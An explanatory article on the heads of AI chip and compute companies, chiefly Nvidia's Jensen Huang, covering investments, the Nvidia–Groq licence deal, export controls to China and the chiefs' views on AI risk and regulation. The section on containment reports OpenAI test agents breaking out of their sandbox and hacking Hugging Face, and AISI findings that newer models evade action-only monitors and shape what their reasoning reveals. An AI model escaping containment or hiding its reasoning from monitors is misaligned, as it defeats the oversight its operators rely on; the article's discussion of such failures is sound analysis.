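# AI chip and compute company chiefs on AI risk, safety and regulation

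## The companies that supply AI computing and the people who run them

Advanced AI systems run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need these chips to train models and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. A small group of companies designs, manufactures or rents out the chips, and the people who run those companies have become political figures. The best known is Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a US company that reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier. Huang and the other chiefs sell to AI developers, often invest in them, and negotiate with governments over who may buy the chips.

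### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell generation of AI chips but owns no chip factory. The nearest substitute comes from AMD, the only other company with a large business in graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. In a letter to Huang, the US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre GPUs at roughly 90%. That figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, some of them with help from Broadcom, so it somewhat overstates Nvidia's share of AI computing as a whole. Software strengthens Nvidia's position, because developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving them to another maker's chip takes time and money.

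To turn the design into a chip, a factory prints circuit patterns on silicon with a lithography machine. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Nikon and Canon, in Japan, sell lithography machines that use older light sources. No company could replace ASML within a few years.

The factory belongs to TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Samsung and Intel also run factories at or near this level, but neither has won much of the AI business, and a design drawn for one foundry's process needs long rework before another can make it. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a packaging step that joins memory and processor. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) lists manufacturing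 capacity, packaging and memory as the points where supply has struggled to keep up with demand.

Finished chips go into data centres. Oracle and CoreWeave buy them by the tens of thousands and rent out access to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do the same on a larger scale, and dozens of smaller firms compete with them. A customer who loses one provider can usually switch to another, if that provider has spare chips and electricity.

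Governments regulate AI partly through these companies because there are so few of them. One firm supplies the lithography machines, about three manufacture the chips, and a handful design them. A rule addressed to five or six firms therefore reaches most of the world's supply. Chips are also easier to control than trained models, because a chip is a physical object with a maker and a buyer, while anyone can copy a model's files in minutes. But ASML answers to the Dutch government and TSMC to Taiwan's, so Washington needs those governments' cooperation or some legal power over the companies. And a rule on selling chips does not by itself stop a foreign customer from renting them over a network.

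The main tool is the export control, a rule that forbids a company to sell certain technology to particular countries or buyers without a government licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules, decides on licence applications and investigates breaches. BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They required a licence for any chip that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's two best products at the time, the A100 and H100, exceeded both. The same package restricted sales to Chinese supercomputer projects, sales of equipment to China's most advanced chip factories, and work by Americans at those factories. It also covered chips that foreign foundries such as TSMC make with American technology.

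### The chiefs

Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games. Huang has run it since, except for eleven days in November 2026 between his resignation and Nvidia's announcement of his return. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave also still run companies they helped found. Most of the others are hired executives, whom a board can replace more easily, as Intel's board did in 2024 with its chief executive. Where the table gives no end date, the person still held the post at the end of 2025, or in Huang's case in December 2026.

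| Chief | Company and role in the chain | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia, designs AI chips | Chief executive since 1993, except 12–23 November 2026 |
| Lisa Su | AMD, designs AI chips | Chief executive since October 2014 |
| Morris Chang | TSMC, foundry | Founder; chairman 1987–2018 |
| C.C. Wei | TSMC | Chief executive since June 2018, also chairman since June 2024 |
| Peter Wennink | ASML, lithography machines | Chief executive July 2013–April 2024 |
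| Christophe Fouquet | ASML | Chief executive since April 2024 |
| Pat Gelsinger | Intel, designs and manufactures chips | Chief executive February 2021–December 2024 |
| Lip-Bu Tan | Intel | Chief executive since March 2025 |
| Masayoshi Son | SoftBank, finances AI and owns most of Arm | Founder (1981), chairman and chief executive |
| Hock Tan | Broadcom, custom AI chips and networking | Since 2006 |
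| Cristiano Amon | Qualcomm, phone chips, now also AI chips | Since June 2021 |
| Rene Haas | Arm, licenses processor designs | Since February 2022 |
| Larry Ellison | Oracle, data centres | Chief executive until 2014, then chairman and technology chief |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | 2014–September 2025, at first jointly with Mark Hurd |
| Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia | Oracle | Joint chief executives since September 2025 |
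| Michael Intrator | CoreWeave, rents out AI chips | Since its founding in 2017 |

### Who has money in whom

When these chiefs discuss how fast AI should grow or what a safety rule would cost, they usually have a financial interest in the answer, and often in the success of one particular developer. For example, Su's company, AMD, agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with chips drawing six gigawatts of power, with the first gigawatt scheduled for the second half of 2026. In return, OpenAI received a warrant giving it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. The right takes effect in stages, as OpenAI installs the chips and as AMD's share price passes set levels, the last of which is $600. AMD therefore benefits if OpenAI keeps building, and OpenAI also benefits if AMD's shares rise.

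Son has tied SoftBank even more closely to OpenAI. In December 2025, SoftBank completed a large investment that brought its stake in OpenAI to about 11%, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion. It had sold its entire Nvidia stake for $5.8 billion in October 2025 to help fund such commitments. SoftBank also owns nearly 90% of Arm, whose designs are used in the general-purpose processors that work alongside Nvidia's GPUs in many AI servers.

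Son is also chairman of Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and Nvidia joined as a technology partner. The partners intended to spend $500 billion over four years, but had not raised that sum when they announced the project. By September 2025 they had named sites for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity, and the first, in Abilene, Texas, was already running Nvidia chips in Oracle's cloud.

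Nvidia has become an investor on a similar scale. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, its holdings in private companies grew from $3.4 billion to $22.3 billion in the year to January 2026. Nvidia announced an investment in Anthropic during that year, and by February 2026 it was completing an agreement to invest in OpenAI, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) noted. It had also guaranteed $3.5 billion of land, power and building costs for young data-centre companies. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026), using OpenAI and CoreWeave as examples, reported that critics call such deals circular because Nvidia invests in customers that then buy its chips. The customers do get chips, and they may well have bought them anyway. But the arrangement makes demand harder for outsiders to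 judge, and it gives Huang a second reason to want the developers to expand. Nvidia also depends on very few buyers, with two direct customers accounting for 36% of its revenue that year.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia's largest deal of this period was with a competitor, Groq, which Jonathan Ross founded in 2016 (it has no connection with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot). Groq designs a chip for inference alone, which it calls a language processing unit, or LPU. A GPU keeps most of a model's numerical weights in separate memory and has to fetch them repeatedly. The LPU holds them in a few hundred megabytes of very fast memory on the chip itself, so answers come back with less delay. Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient than GPUs for running language models. Nvidia's lead is weakest in inference, which is why Groq mattered despite its small size.

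On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Ross, the company's president Sunny Madra and other staff would move to Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running GroqCloud, which rents its chips to customers. w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) gives Ross's new title as chief software architect. The Korean news report *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전* (권 [Kwon], 2026) says that some 150 to 200 engineers also moved.

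The price usually quoted for Nvidia's deal with Groq is $20 billion. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) traces that figure to the broadcaster CNBC, which got it from Alex Davis, head of the investment firm Disruptive and a backer of Groq. Nvidia's accounts show $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. Two shareholders who later sued say, according to Kwon, that about $17 billion went to Groq as a licence fee and the other $3 billion was Nvidia stock for some of the executives and employees. Both totals are more than double Groq's last valuation of $6.9 billion.

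In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes the company's shares and so gains control of it, along with its products and contracts. Companies must report a merger of this size in advance to the competition authorities, who can go to court to stop it. Nvidia said in its annual report that it bought none of Groq's shares, existing products or customer contracts. Groq kept its technology and may license it to others.

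The critics' best evidence is in the same accounts. Nvidia valued the licensed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion, about 85% of the total, as goodwill, which it attributes mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology. A buyer records goodwill when it takes over a working business and pays more than the identifiable assets are worth. Accounting rules and antitrust law define a business differently, so the entry doesn't prove that Nvidia acquired a business under antitrust law. But it suggests that Nvidia paid mostly for the people, and a licence to Groq's designs is worth less to a rival once the people who would have improved them work for Nvidia.

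Warren and Blumenthal made that last argument in their March 2026 letter. They called the deal in effect an acquisition and asked Huang whether Nvidia had structured it that way to escape review. They cited a federal regulation that requires authorities to judge a deal by its substance and ignore any device meant to avoid the duty to report a merger. They also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some inference work until the Nvidia deal ended the talks.

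The Justice Department opened an inquiry into Nvidia's Groq deal soon after it was announced and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on the *New York Times*. The department could seek fines, though few expect it to undo the deal. Stanciuc thinks the case would be hard to win, because antitrust law usually asks whether a buyer has gained control of the other company, and a licence that Groq can also grant to others gives Nvidia no such control. Nvidia has defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers, but that defence does not explain why the deal took the form of a licence.

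Within months, Nvidia turned Groq's design into a product, a rack of inference chips called the Groq 3 LPX. It announced the rack in March 2026, and *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) dates full production to August. Groq has become mainly a cloud company. In June it confirmed that it was raising $650 million to rebuild, according to *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (Dina, 2026). A Chinese trade report, *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (CBINEWS, 2026), said that Groq then had 13 data centres and wanted 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027. Part of that capacity will come from Nvidia's LPX racks, so Groq is now a customer for a product based on its own invention. A $350 million round in August valued Groq at $3.5 billion, about half its earlier valuation. *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026) reports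 that Nvidia joined the round, but *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes Nvidia's participation only as planned.

The two shareholders who sued, both former Groq engineers, filed their case in Delaware on 2 October 2026. They say the board gave away the technology and the engineering team without a shareholder vote or any serious attempt to get the best price, and that ordinary shareholders lost billions of dollars and were left with a shell. The August valuation seems inconsistent with calling Groq a shell, though Nvidia's own money may have helped to set it. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* lists Groq's directors and a former officer as the defendants, while Kwon's report adds Nvidia. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought considerable value to its investors and staff.

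## What the chiefs say about AI catastrophe and safety rules

Jensen Huang's public dispute with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, began over jobs. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The next month, in Paris, Huang told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening and expensive that only Anthropic should build it. On the *Big Technology* podcast that summer, Amodei denied ever saying anything of the kind and called the claim "an outrageous lie". He said he wanted developers to compete over safety and copy each other's good practices. Anthropic pointed to his support for transparency rules that would bind every developer, including Anthropic. Huang's description was unfair to that position, but strict rules do tend to favour companies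 that can afford to comply, and Huang has kept making that charge. The two men also disagree about selling chips to China.

Huang was once more open to new laws. In early 2023, according to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia chief urges laws, standards for safe AI*, he said that legal norms for using AI "have to be developed". By November of that year, he expected existing agencies to regulate it, with the road-safety agency overseeing AI in cars and the aviation agency overseeing AI in aircraft. Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer* reports that he scorned the idea of a "universal, galactic, planetary" system of AI governance.

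Huang has also grown surer that there is no catastrophe to prevent. In December 2025, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely" (Ticong, *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*, 2025). In March 2026, he still saw value in warnings: "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). By July, he was calling predictions that AI would end humanity or eliminate half of American jobs "complete nonsense". *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (Axios, 2026) also reports his view that frightening workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger.

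### September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay proposing that developers slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Days earlier a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Technology shares fell on 14 September, and Nvidia's fell by 3.4%. That day President Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, an investors' conference in Los Angeles, and called the fear of AI a hoax.

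Accounts differ on how far Huang went along with him. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Huang agreed and praised Trump for seeing through the issue. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that Huang did not adopt the word "hoax". He also credited Coxon with "great courage" and advised any company that thinks it has lost control to stop for a while or slow down, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. (Dina's headline puts that remark in August, but Huang made it at the September summit.)

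Huang would leave the decision to each company. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, he called safety an engineering problem, not a legal one, and said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Sizov, 2026) gives the fullest account of that talk. At a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, Huang argued that lawmakers should regulate products instead of treating AI like social media (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*).

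In an interview that CBS News began to release on 18 September, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He called the warnings from AI leaders irresponsible and said they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) quotes this remark at length.

### Can engineers contain the agents?

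Huang made his case in most detail to Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* podcast host, in an interview published on 23 September. Much of it concerned a group of OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. During a test they had broken out of their sealed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. (Nvidia now owns the site, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*.)

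*'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang saw two engineering failures in the escape. The first was in containment, because OpenAI had not isolated the agents properly. The second was in alignment, by which Huang means telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. He returned to containment in a *Fortune* interview on 14 October (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). Websites used to infect computers with viruses until browsers began to run each site in isolation, and he thinks agents need the same treatment. He also said he would accept no hacks or scams, whereas Altman had recently said the world might have to accept some in return for AI's benefits.

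The comparison with browsers is helpful up to a point. A browser can display most pages without touching the rest of the computer, but an agent is useful largely because it can reach files, passwords and networks, and each permission it gets weakens its containment. Browser makers also still have to fix flaws that let websites escape, decades after the problem first appeared, so "no incidents" is a demanding standard.

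Containment also depends on noticing when an agent misbehaves. Monitoring is part of Huang's remedy, but it is becoming harder as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, and newer models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. These results don't show that a strong container would fail.

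Klein asked what should happen if the labs do not know how to align their systems. "Don't ship the product," Huang said. Klein pointed out that OpenAI had not shipped these agents and that they had escaped during an experiment. Huang replied that a lab in that position should find the cause and fix it, but that if a lab said it had no way to contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He promised that Nvidia would close too if it ever lost control of its own work, according to Huxiu's *黄仁勋接受纽约时报专访* (2026).

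Klein objected to trusting the labs to police themselves, and Huang's rule is open to that objection. A lab can nearly always say that it has found the fault and is working on it. Unless an outside body can overrule it, the rule would close a lab only if the lab admits it can't fix the fault.

Klein also cited a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who wrote that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, saying "These are companies with agency" and that nobody was forcing them to release untested products. He said it was new to him for company heads to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules as a condition of slowing down. Huang is right that any company can hold back its own product. But the employees worry that a lab that waits will lose customers to rivals that don't, while the danger remains. An agreement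 among the labs might solve that problem, but it carries a legal risk. TechSpot reports an antitrust suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI over just such an agreement. That makes the request for antitrust relief more reasonable than Huang allows, though relief from product liability is much harder to justify.

Huang would rather rely on existing laws, including civil and criminal liability. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reports that he does not oppose regulation as such but considers the current alarm a distraction. Liability works best when the harm is limited, the victim can identify who caused it and the company can pay. A hacked website could meet all three conditions. But an accident that killed thousands of people would bankrupt most companies well before they had compensated the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason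 to prevent one. Existing law therefore deals better with the harms Huang takes seriously than with those he dismisses.

Huang welcomes outside safety auditors, which the employees' letter also proposed, and he compared them to auditors in finance. But the law requires public companies to hire financial auditors, and a week earlier he had said that AI needed no new laws. Voluntary audits would be better than none, though the labs with the most to hide could refuse them.

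He also wants labs to put more of their effort into testing. He estimates that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification (checking that a design works) and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable. He expects the labs' ratio to reverse and says the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Safety researchers have long asked for a shift in that direction. The comparison with chips is loose, though. Engineers can check a chip against a specification of what its circuits should do. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose AI model, so a lab could adopt Nvidia's ratio and still not know which tests would reveal a dangerous system.

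Huang treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as ordinary computer engineering. Software has long helped design the computers that run the next generation of software. He concedes that the cycle is getting faster but says companies will still need to test each version before releasing it. Testing is a safeguard only if people can evaluate new versions as quickly as AI produces them.

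### Hinton's 10% and the radiologists

Klein cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, that AI has about a 10% chance of destroying society. Huang called the estimate irresponsible and said it had no basis in science. He recalled that Hinton had once advised against training more radiologists. In 2016 Hinton did say that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still need radiologists. This is a good reason to distrust Hinton's forecasts about employment, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. Both Hinton's 10% and Huang's zero are personal judgements, and zero is the more extreme claim.

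Radiologists are also Huang's main example on jobs. He says the purpose of their job is to diagnose disease and reading scans is one task within it, so automating that task need not eliminate the job. He accepts that some jobs, such as certain call-centre work, consist almost entirely of one task and could disappear. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, as he also said at a Stanford Graduate School of Business event in April 2026. Klein asked why employers would not use AI for the new jobs too if it were cheaper than people. Huang answered that forecasts of mass unemployment leave out human ambition, which keeps creating new wants and industries. This answer explains why people will want more goods and services, but not why employers will need people to produce them.

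Some scholars share Huang's doubts about superintelligence but not his view that existing laws are enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI changes society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how capable the models are. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience to AI's harms as the most neglected defence.

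### Zero risk, closed labs and Nvidia's interests

Huang's "zero" is consistent with "shut the labs down" if he believes that no lab will ever be unable to contain its experiments, and so never expects a closure. But he justified closure by saying that "the cost to humanity, the damage is too great". If an uncontained lab could do that much damage, the risk stays low only if labs notice the problem and stop in time, and nobody can put the chance of their failing at exactly zero. He was more careful in his other remarks to CBS, saying, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should."

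Huang's support for open models, which anyone can download and run, creates another difficulty. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate on 3 December that such models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. They do, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model after publishing it, and closing the lab would not contain them.

Nvidia would profit from most of what Huang recommends. Fast development sells chips, and so would a tenfold increase in evaluation. Open models lower costs for the companies that build with them, while, as Nolan points out, the spending on hardware still goes to Nvidia. On 28 September Nvidia also launched a safety platform for agents. Part of it, OpenShell, restricts an agent's access to files and networks, and another part, Sentry, runs on Nvidia's own processors and can stop an agent that tries to get out. An Nvidia vice president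 said that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if labs had used it early enough, which is a seller's claim about a new product. At a conference in Washington on 2 December, Huang called for agents to have minimum permissions, continuous monitoring and adversarial tests before release, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C.*

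By contrast, Nvidia would lose a customer and perhaps an investment if a large lab closed, and a general slowdown would hurt it too, as the fall in its shares suggested. Huang's own interests don't make his arguments wrong, but they are at least as plain as the ulterior motives he attributes to the labs' leaders when they warn about AI.

### Masayoshi Son's benign superintelligence

Masayoshi Son of SoftBank expects the kind of AI that Huang dismisses as science fiction, and he wants to build it. He has predicted superhuman machines for years, though his dates and definitions have changed.

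| When he spoke | What Son predicted |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Computers with an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years |
| October 2023 | Within ten years, artificial general intelligence ten times as intelligent as all humans combined |
| June 2024 | Within ten years, artificial superintelligence 10,000 times as intelligent as humans |
| October 2024 | The same superintelligence by 2035 |

Son defines artificial superintelligence as AI 10,000 times as intelligent as humans, but he has not explained how anyone would measure this. No test defines what "10,000 times as intelligent" means, so his forecast will be hard to check even once the date arrives. He was more specific about the cost in October 2024, when he told an investment conference in Riyadh that superintelligence would require 400 gigawatts of power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion of investment. SoftBank has a large stake in OpenAI,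 which gives it a strong incentive to persuade others that such spending will pay off.

He has acknowledged some danger. In 2017 he said that superintelligence would be a risk if people misused it and a partner if they used it in good spirit. When he met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in December 2025, he discussed what the machines themselves might do. He said that people would be to superintelligence roughly what goldfish are to people. He saw no cause for alarm, since people treat their pets kindly and a machine that does not eat protein has no reason to eat us.

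These reassurances are weak. People are kind to pets but have driven many other species to extinction, usually because they wanted the land, not because they hated or ate them. A superintelligence might also want resources that people need, and Son's figure of 400 gigawatts suggests how much electricity it could use.

Huang and Son are optimistic for nearly opposite reasons. Huang says that AI is software with no will of its own and that people will stay in control. Son expects AI to surpass people so completely that their safety would depend on its goodwill. If Son is right about how capable AI will become, Huang's plan to contain it looks much less secure.

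### Other chiefs

Rene Haas, who runs SoftBank's chip-design company Arm, has been more worried than either of them. He told Bloomberg in 2023 that his greatest fear was humans losing control of AI systems, and that people needed some override to shut them down. Huang also wants people to be able to stop an agent, but he treats loss of control as an engineering fault rather than something to worry about.

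Lisa Su of AMD has said less about catastrophe than about regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, she supported a single, thoughtful federal approach to AI instead of differing state rules, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave agreed. Uniform rules would be simpler for the two companies' customers to follow, but she did not say in her answer how strict the rules should be.

Jonathan Ross, who moved from Groq to Nvidia, goes further than Huang on jobs, predicting in a 2025 podcast interview that AI would cause a labour shortage. He expected AI to make goods cheaper, so some people would choose to work less, while new industries created jobs that employers would struggle to fill. Both this prediction and Huang's appeal to ambition depend on AI not taking the new jobs as well.

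Larry Ellison of Oracle has described constant AI surveillance as a benefit, though many people would count it among AI's dangers. At a meeting with financial analysts in September 2024, he predicted that AI would monitor constant video from police body cameras, street cameras and cars, and report problems. He said the police would behave better and "citizens will be on their best behavior". Oracle sells the databases and data centres that such a system would need. The system would work only if the AI stayed under control, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

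Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, has turned from chips to the values of AI models. In 2025 he became executive chair and head of technology at Gloo, a company that provides technology to churches and other Christian organisations. That July, Gloo released the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions that test whether a model's answers help a person to live well. It covers seven areas:

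- character and virtue
- close relationships
- happiness
- meaning and purpose
- mental and physical health
- financial stability
- faith and spirituality

Other language models grade many of the answers. Gloo then combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, which lowers a model's result more for one very low score than an ordinary average would. For example, six scores of 80 and one of 20 average about 71, but their geometric mean is about 66.

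The best of the 28 models in Gloo's first test scored 72 out of 100, and models did particularly badly on faith. The low faith scores may reflect a real gap in how models discuss religion, but they also depend on Gloo's decision to count faith as one of seven equal parts of a good life, which many secular users would not accept. The benchmark also uses "alignment" in a different sense from Huang's. A model could give wise and compassionate advice in every answer and still break out of a test environment if someone gave it a task and the tools to escape.

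## Nvidia, chip sales to China and the tracking of chips

Jensen Huang wants Nvidia to sell chips to China that are somewhat behind the company's best, while Dario Amodei wants the United States to sell China no powerful chips. Both say their policy would protect America's lead in AI. They disagree about how soon Chinese companies could replace Nvidia and about which years of AI development will matter most.

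### The arguments for and against selling

Huang argues that if US law keeps Nvidia out of China, Chinese customers will buy from Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. Huawei can then spend the money on better chips without competing with Nvidia, and developers will write software for Ascend instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Once the chips are good enough, Huawei will sell them to other countries too. Huang concludes that the US gains by selling China older generations of chips, because this keeps Chinese developers on American technology while American customers still get the newest chips first.

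Huang made this case again on 1 December 2026, in remarks prepared for two House committees. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei became a leading supplier of 5G mobile networks, but no American company was a major maker of that equipment. Nvidia, by contrast, already leads in AI chips, and its CUDA software helps it keep customers.

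Nvidia would also earn a great deal from the policy. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in May 2025. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he thinks national security requires some limits on sales, and that American companies should be free to compete within them.

Amodei said in a July 2026 statement that "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." He had given his reasons that January in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and that developers will probably build the most powerful AI systems during those years. He fears the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems for repression at home and military power abroad. On this view, it would be a mistake to give up the advantage now to protect Nvidia's market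 share later.

If Amodei is right about the timing, a stronger Huawei in the 2030s is an acceptable downside. Huang expects no such turning point, so he gives more weight to who supplies the world's computers in the long run.

### From the H20 to the H200

US policy has moved back and forth between these positions. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits so that it could sell the chip in China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which halted sales and led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July, after Huang met the president, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying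 it.

In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. The government collects its share as a tariff on licensed H200s when they enter the US on their way to China. The next month, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such sales and began considering applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Sellers had to meet security conditions and show that American customers would not face shortages.

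H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, so they were worth less than $1 billion. EconoTimes adds that Chinese restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling all the H200s covered by its US licences, and that the company took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of its financial year. Beijing was willing to turn away legal Nvidia chips, presumably to build up its own suppliers. This is a problem for Huang's argument, because American permission to sell cannot keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's technology if their own government objects.

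### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that the company made up for this by linking many of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips. It also uses roughly four times as much electricity, but Huawei's customers can accept this because China has plenty of electricity.

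Making enough chips is a harder problem. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment. This raises costs and leaves more chips faulty. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

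This shortage weakens the first step of Huang's argument. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold in China takes little business from Huawei and mostly adds to China's total computing power. His argument is stronger over ten years, because a guaranteed home market makes it easier to pay for new factories. That market can grow quickly. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose from 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before the US controls of 2022, and would surely have continued without them.

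### Huang's resignation and return

According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over undisclosed relationships, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for diverting chips to China. Mollman adds that US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, but that Huang denies giving her confidential information or believing that she was an agent.

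Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, stood in for him. During his eleven-day absence, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China, even though it had US approval to do so.

The board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia said that the directors had heard from senior US government officials and were confident that his return posed no risk to national security. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The government's assurance carries less weight because the administration was not neutral. Trump publicly pressed for Huang's return and phoned him twice while he was out of office. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board.

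### The rule on remote access

While Kress was in charge, the government closed a large gap in its export controls. Until then, Chinese companies that could not import certain Nvidia chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the end of the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

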